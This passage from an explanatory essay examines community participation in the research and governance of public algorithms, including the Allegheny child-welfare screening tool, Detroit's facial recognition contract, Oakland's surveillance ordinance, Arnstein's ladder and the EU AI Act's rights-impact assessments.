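Even participants who are well paid and properly credited may dislike how the research portrays them. In *Suspending Damage*, Tuck (2009) criticises "damage-centered research", which documents a community's pain to win reparation. Tuck, whose family comes from an Alaskan island community, compares the strategy to a lawsuit. In the 1940s, the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark found that Black children aged three to five preferred white dolls to black ones. The lawyer Thurgood Marshall used their results as evidence of injury in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in American public schools.

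The argument omitted findings that didn't fit. In an earlier version of the study, Black children preferred black dolls by the age of seven, and white children aged three to five also preferred black dolls. Tuck acknowledges that the case had a tremendous effect and that communities once needed such research. But she worries that winning this way leads communities to think of themselves as broken. She called for a moratorium on damage-centred research while communities wrote their own ethical guidelines and considered what research could do for them.

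Tuck wants researchers to study people's hopes and choices as well as their losses. She and a group of young New Yorkers took this approach when they studied the GED, an alternative to a high school diploma. They found that young people valued the GED partly as a way out of dehumanising schools, although earlier researchers had considered it nearly worthless.

Courts and regulators will still ask for evidence of injury, so communities sometimes have to provide it. Research on algorithms can at least describe the system as well as the people it harms. The study of the health-care algorithm did this by identifying a decision that somebody could change.

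### The terms set on Skid Row

Some communities set conditions before they let researchers in. The Los Angeles Community Action Network organises low-income residents of Skid Row, a neighbourhood with many unhoused people and a heavy police presence. It is also one of the community partners that Pierre and colleagues thank. Copeland and Wells (2024), in *‘The Real Data Set’*, describe how it works with academics, mostly on the basis of 15 months that Wells spent observing its meetings and events. Its main expectations were:

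- Researchers should help before they ask for anything. Staff told Wells to volunteer first, and she did so for nine months before starting her research.
- Partnerships should last for years and cover more than one project.
- Partners should share the organisation's values, including its commitment to Black liberation and its wish to abolish racist institutions instead of reforming them.
- Members should lead. In 2019 they ran a survey with university partners, using questions based on their own experience, and the organisation wanted the results to lead to action.
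- Academics should not take all the credit.

The organisation enforced the last of these in public. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it worked with researchers at the University of Southern California to build hand-washing stations for unhoused residents. When a university news outlet published an article focused on the university's role, the organisation complained on Facebook that the article cast the academics as "saviors". Nine days later, it shared an article it had written with its university partners, describing what each side had contributed.

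These terms make it harder for researchers to collect data and then leave. They also exclude doctoral students who can't afford to volunteer for nine months, and choosing partners for their values may make unwelcome findings less likely. The organisation could probably insist on its terms because researchers from several universities wanted to work with it. If a small or new group set the same terms, researchers might go elsewhere.

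The organisation's executive director, Pete White, said its survey could produce better data than academics would, but Copeland and Wells don't test this claim. In the same year, an official count showed that homelessness in Los Angeles had risen, and members thought the true figure was higher. When a panel of members responded to the count, the organisation called the panel "the real data set". People who live on Skid Row may well notice neighbours whom the official counters missed, but they can't see the rest of the county. Recounting a random selection of blocks with residents' help would show whether the official figure was too low.

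Copeland and Wells acknowledge that they studied an unusual organisation with a dynamic director, whose speeches supply many of their quotations. Wells had also become a member. She chose her research questions without the organisation, so her own study was not participatory research. The organisation has a good claim to speak for the members who sit on its committees and lead its surveys, but a weaker claim to speak for everyone on Skid Row, since residents who want more police patrols are unlikely to join.

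## Whether community findings change decisions

A community can choose its spokespeople carefully, gather sound evidence and still find that nobody acts on it. Portrait AI's users, for instance, got only an apology. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that audits don't guarantee accountability, because somebody else has to use the information they produce. The difference between knowing about a harm and having the power to stop it matters most when a government runs the system, since people can't opt out of police cameras or a child-protection hotline the way they can delete an app.

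### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give people over the result. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents manage the programme | Citizen power |
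| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats where people make decisions | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the participants | Non-participation |
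| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on committees that exist to win their support | Non-participation |

Her example of consultation is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a proposal for federal money. Residents demanded to know why they had no part in writing it. Officials told the 300 people present that the meeting was itself "participation in planning" and asked for a show of hands on each part of the proposal.

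Consultation can also produce misleading answers. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children. Arnstein thought they asked for something small because they hoped they might get it. If they had known free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A survey about how an algorithm should explain its scores has the same weakness if it leaves out the option of having no scores.

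Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. Residents want different things, as do officials, and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. According to the American Planning Association's summary of her article, she lists criticisms of citizen control but still recommends it. Her ranking is also based only on how much power residents have. Residents in full control can still misjudge a problem, and officials who only consult them may still follow every suggestion.

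### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) applied this criticism to AI. They warned researchers about participation-washing, which means presenting consultation as shared control when participants could not change the outcome. The problem is partly that "participation" can mean three things. It can mean work, such as labeling images for a training set, which people often do unpaid or unknowingly. It can also mean consultation, usually in a short project, or a long partnership that aims at justice. The last is closest to the shared control of community-based participatory research.

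Sloane and colleagues also explain why even sincere consultation may lose its effect. A company might hold workshops in one city and then sell the product in fifty others where conditions differ. Consulting people again in each city would cost money, and software is profitable largely because a company can add customers at little extra cost. The first city's advice therefore counts for less as the product spreads.

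*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) discusses a second risk, that companies will profit from what a community makes. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane, a project to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, chose their own roles and produced 46 benchmarks. But companies could use the results to improve their own products without giving anything back.

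In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language, then refused to give the recordings to companies. Holding data that companies wanted gave them leverage. People whom a government scores by algorithm rarely have such leverage, because the government already has their records.

### What surveys of participatory AI have found

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had worked on them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for instance by choosing which data it used, and only eight involved them in deciding what the system was for. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 projects. Three projects kept community members involved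 throughout.

None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether, but a team that abandoned its system after the first workshop would probably not have published a paper about designing it, so the sample may leave out cases where participants did. The interviews are better evidence of how little was up for discussion. Researchers said that managers, funders and academic deadlines limited what they could offer participants, and that people could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it would. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

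*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a different impression. Many of the 131 participatory AI projects in its newer online atlas let people take part at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
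| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Both collections suggest that people rarely influence the model itself. They differ sharply on whether people help define the problem, mainly because they include different projects. Mushkani's atlas includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions, which excludes a lot of weak consultation. Only six of its 131 projects are classified as public consultation, while 39 are classified as community-led. The atlas is useful for finding examples of shared control, but not for estimating how common it is. It also can't show how often participants changed a decision, because a project needed only a documented way for them to do so.

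More than half of the projects are in four countries, with 35 in the United States, 16 in the United Kingdom, 13 in Canada and seven in Kenya. Latin America has seven and Asia 11. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so the map partly reflects which projects have web pages in those languages.

### The child-welfare score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, the tool gives a risk score from 1 to 20, and a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. According to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website, the score predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years of an investigation. The tool uses government records, including those on mental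 health treatment, drug use, jail and Medicaid, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes.

The county had a reasonable motive for using the tool. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), screeners already had access to hundreds of pieces of information about each family but found it hard to use them systematically. Officials told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that the tool would assist human decisions, not replace them. However, the authorities decide which children enter foster care, so a high score predicts what the authorities will do, which is not quite the same as predicting danger to a child. The health-care algorithm similarly predicted spending instead of illness.

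*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines eight documents that the county wrote or commissioned. In one, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. Another lists the people the county consulted, including its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but does not mention families the county had investigated. When people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned.

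The county also commissioned an ethical review, which approved the tool. The reviewers found it hard to think of an ethical objection to using the most accurate predictive instrument. Pandey and Saxena object that the reviewers never asked whether signs of poverty should count as signs of risk to a child. A tool's accuracy doesn't answer that question, because a tool could predict foster care very well if caseworkers removed children from poor families more readily than from others.

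For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, employees and service providers. They found that distrust of the existing system was a major reason people felt uneasy about algorithms. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped develop the Allegheny tool, so at least one of its developers heard these concerns. But the workshops took place in 2018, too late to affect the tool's original design.

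Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked more directly whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom agencies had investigated or child welfare workers, and some were both. Of the 32 who answered a survey question on whether current tools would improve outcomes, 19 said no, five said yes and eight were neutral.

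One mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and took her child. She expected that if agencies used a score, parents would also have to "fight this computer system". Others thought the agencies were measuring the wrong thing. A former foster child who now ran a private agency said that if a family had six past cases, the system had failed to help six times, and that the cases were no evidence about the parents. Participants suggested using the data to evaluate caseworkers and foster homes, advising teachers and doctors when not to report a family, and giving money directly to parents. A minority thought the tools could reduce individual workers' bias while bigger reforms were under way.

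These workshops are good evidence of what parents object to, and they produced ideas a county might not think of. They are weaker evidence about Allegheny, since most participants lived in New York or California. Stapleton and colleagues also recruited 13 of the participants through an organisation that trains parents as advocates, so the group was probably more critical than parents in general.

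Some participants feared that the tools would leave workers' prejudices in place because workers could still overrule the score. In Allegheny, overruling the score seems to have reduced racial disparity. Pandey and Saxena cite a study which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in investigation rates, and that workers reduced it to 9%. The comparison doesn't show whether the disparity was larger or smaller before the county had a tool. The workers reduced the disparity with little help. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which call screeners received minimal information about the tool, thought it unreliable and made a game of working out how it behaved.

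In 2022, people filed civil rights complaints about the tool. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported the complaints and concerns that the tool could harden bias against people with disabilities. The county told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) that it used disability-related data because it helped predict whether a child would be removed, and that it knew of no concerns about these variables from earlier evaluations or "community feedback". But the list of people the county had consulted does not include the families most likely to raise such concerns.

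A couple with disabilities has since sued. Their daughter has been with foster parents since December 2021, according to TribLive, a local news site. Their lawyers say a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against the unnecessary removal of children, reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case this spring. The ruling doesn't establish that the couple's account is true. The defendants are all people, but the algorithm is likely to come up if there is a trial.

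As of 2024, the county still evaluated the tool by its accuracy and by racial disparities in investigations. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that mentioned the objection to treating poverty as risk, even to reject it. The county also runs Hello Baby, which *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes as a lower-risk use of prediction. The program identifies families with newborns who might benefit from services, and families can decline. Some of Stapleton and colleagues' participants had suggested using predictions to offer help, while others feared that any contact with services would lead to more reports. Neither source credits affected families with the idea for Hello Baby.

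### Facial recognition in Detroit

Detroit residents did get to speak to the people making the decision. Project Green Light is a network of cameras that send live video from local businesses to the police. In 2017 the police signed a contract for facial recognition software and began using it with the network. Pandey and Saxena report that the police did this without public input or the city council's approval.

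By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the software at council hearings, but on 29 September the council voted to extend the contract. The organiser Tawana Petty had told councilmembers that the technology was racially biased, and that Detroit was using it on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered that people wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice for victims of crime.

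Pandey and Saxena argue that Tate turned a claim about racism into a preference about public safety, which he could then weigh against other preferences. This fairly describes the exchange as they quote it, but both quotations come from a radio station's short report of the meeting, which may leave out a good deal. The minutes or a recording would show whether other members responded to Petty's point. Petty's argument also combined two claims that the council could have examined separately. The council could have tested whether the software made more mistakes with Black faces, but no test could settle whether a majority-Black city should accept surveillance that other cities had rejected.

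The coalition had more success with legislation. In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police or other departments adopt new surveillance technology. But the ordinance lets the police act without approval in "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would decide what counted as exigent, that the council would approve extensions in closed session, and that repeated extensions could cancel out the rule. (Pandey and Saxena's introduction applies this criticism to Oakland's ordinance, but Petty was talking about Detroit's.) A city needs some way to act in an emergency, but it could limit the abuse Petty feared by defining an emergency in the ordinance and making each exception expire after a fixed number of days.

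### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Campaigners in Oakland, California, won rules on surveillance technology before the city made most of the decisions those rules govern. Residents had organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub planned for the city's port. In January 2016 the council set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, separate from the police. A later ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation before approving any surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

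Pandey and Saxena compare Oakland's wording with that of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Allegheny County describes the consultation it has carried out, whereas Oakland's council may not act until consultation has happened. A local group, the Oakland Privacy Coalition, also wrote guidance that became part of the city's official privacy principles. According to this guidance, accountability requires more than "serving as a passive receptacle for feedback".

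The commission still depended on the police for information. In 2021 the organisation Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission had no full-time staff to pursue those documents. In Arnstein's terms, it falls somewhere between placation and partnership, because the council makes the decisions but must get the commission's advice first.

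Pandey and Saxena say little about what the council did with this advice. They mention annual reports and the number of technologies reviewed, but not how many the council rejected or changed. They also leave out the most striking result, which is that Oakland's council banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, a year before Detroit's council extended its contract for the technology. The ban can't be credited entirely to the ordinance, since the two cities have different politics and the campaigners who won the ordinance might have won the ban without it.

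### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena use these three cases to explain why consultation so often changes nothing. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into standard categories so that officials can administer it. In the same way, an agency turns a public meeting into attendance figures and coded comments. Pandey and Saxena say that a "legibility trap" exists when three conditions hold:

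1. The agency can account only for what it has recorded.
2. It chooses the categories for recording participation before anyone takes part.
3. The input that would limit its power most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, doesn't fit those categories.

The report then includes a parent's question about whether her data will be secure but omits another parent's objection to the county scoring families, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Pandey and Saxena add that being ignored repeatedly is itself a harm, because it wears down people's ability to act politically. Their evidence is Petty's remark, after years of campaigning, that she was "beyond exhausted". Her exhaustion is a good reason to interview other campaigners, but one person's experience can't establish that unanswered testimony does more damage than any other long political defeat.

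The documents support parts of this account. For example, Allegheny's description of its meetings records how many were held but very little of what people said. However, each case fits the theory less well than Pandey and Saxena suggest.

They planned to include one community document in each case to see what the official record had left out, but all eight Allegheny documents they list come from the county or its contractors. They rely on Brown and colleagues' workshops for the missing objection, and they don't show that anyone raised it at one of the county's own meetings. The county may have failed to ask the right people, rather than failed to record what they said.

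In Detroit, the opposition got into the record. Pandey and Saxena's summary lists "opposition to contract renewal" among the things documented, which is hard to tell apart from a demand to stop using the software. Petty lost because a majority of the council disagreed with her, and a better form would not have changed the vote.

Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single case in which a well-designed participatory process gave a community real control over a public AI system already in use, without legal authority from outside the agency. They found none in the studies they reviewed. Oakland doesn't count against them by this test, because its commission had legal authority. They conclude that Oakland partially escaped the trap, and that the trap moved from whether the city would listen to whether it would obey the ordinance. This makes the theory rather hard to refute,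 because they can say that a community that fails is in the trap, and that the trap has moved if a community succeeds through the law and then runs into difficulty.

Oakland does count against a stronger reading, in which agencies always filter out whatever would constrain them, and so does a case that Stapleton and colleagues mention. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. This doesn't meet Pandey and Saxena's test either, because the parents and teachers were campaigning, not taking part in a design process. But it shows why it matters that Pandey and Saxena studied only systems that governments had adopted, or laws about adopting them. If an agency drops a proposal after an angry meeting, there is no system left to study, so a sample of adopted systems will mostly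 leave out the cases where people successfully opposed adoption.

Researchers could test the central claim more directly by comparing recordings of public meetings with the official summaries. Suppose 60 speakers ask for changes to a system and 40 ask the agency not to use it. If the summary includes 45 of the requests for changes and 10 of the demands not to use the system, the agency has kept 75% of the requests but only 25% of the demands, as the theory predicts. If the agency keeps both at the same rate and still rejects the demands, the problem is its power to reject them rather than how it records them. The researchers should also publish a measure of agreement between coders, which Pandey and Saxena left out.

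The distinction between record-keeping and power affects the remedy. Pandey and Saxena argue that better record-keeping only filters people's input more finely, yet they also recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system. This is also better record-keeping, but it seems a good idea because officials would then have to reject such demands openly. Their other recommendations concern power. They recommend a law establishing the right to refuse before any particular proposal comes up, an independent reviewing body, a requirement that the agency justify the system, and a new justification every year. Oakland had all four and still struggled to get documents, so money for staff and a penalty for withholding information are probably needed too.

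### The case for consultation without a veto

Officials can have respectable reasons to listen to an affected community and then decide against it. Birhane and colleagues, who support participation, argue that it can't replace democratic institutions, particularly when the government is using its power to coerce people. Voters can't remove the people who happened to attend a workshop, as they can a council, and those with the least money or time usually don't attend.

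Several groups may also be affected in different ways. A parent under investigation wants to avoid a false alarm, while a child who is being beaten needs the county to catch the case. Stapleton and colleagues' participants included only one former foster child and one adoptee, and nobody under 18. Giving parents a veto over the Allegheny tool would leave these children without a say. In Detroit, Tate claimed to speak for victims of crime, many of whom are presumably Black residents too. Neither he nor Petty could show what most Black Detroiters wanted without a survey.

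Consultation can also improve a system that people can't stop. Several of Stapleton and colleagues' participants who opposed risk scores still recommended leaving out postcodes, checking regularly for racial bias and counting a family's strengths as well as its problems, all of which a county could do while keeping its tool.

These are good arguments against giving one group an automatic veto, but they don't justify what happened in Allegheny. Officials can't weigh parents' interests against children's if they haven't heard from the parents. A brief consultation isn't always better than none, because it takes up participants' time and an agency can later use it to claim consent that nobody gave. It would be better to compare a two-hour workshop that an agency may ignore with one after which it must publish its reasons for rejecting each major objection.

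Oakland's ordinance comes close to this second arrangement. The elected council makes the final decision, so it can consider residents who never attend the commission's meetings. But it must first hear the commission and justify the technology, which can give the community real influence over the decision.

### What the law requires

US cities have done the most about surveillance. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had passed some version of the law that Oakland and Detroit adopted, which the American Civil Liberties Union promotes as Community Control Over Police Surveillance. These laws generally require elected representatives to approve a technology in public before the police can use it. In child welfare, by contrast, Stapleton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no regulations governed how agencies could use risk scores, though agencies in at least seven states had adopted or were adopting them.

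US federal guidance covers the federal government's own use of AI, so it doesn't bind a county hotline or a city police department. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights or safety. It replaced this guidance in April 2025 with a memorandum that refers more generally to feedback from end users and the public.

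Some governments rely on disclosure instead. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers that describe the algorithms they use and give residents a way to comment. The UK has a standard template for describing what a public body's algorithm does, what data it uses and who oversees it. Mushkani suggests that such rules should also require public bodies to report who took part, at what stage and which decisions the participants influenced. Registers let people find out that a system exists, which patients ranked by a hospital's software never did, but letting them comment on it is still only consultation.

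The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes beyond disclosure by requiring public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Under Article 27, they must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms those groups might suffer, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems to as late as December 2027.

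The article does not require anyone to consult the affected groups. The Act's preamble mentions only that public bodies could involve representatives of these groups "where appropriate". A welfare office could therefore complete the assessment and list benefit claimants as an affected group without speaking to any of them.
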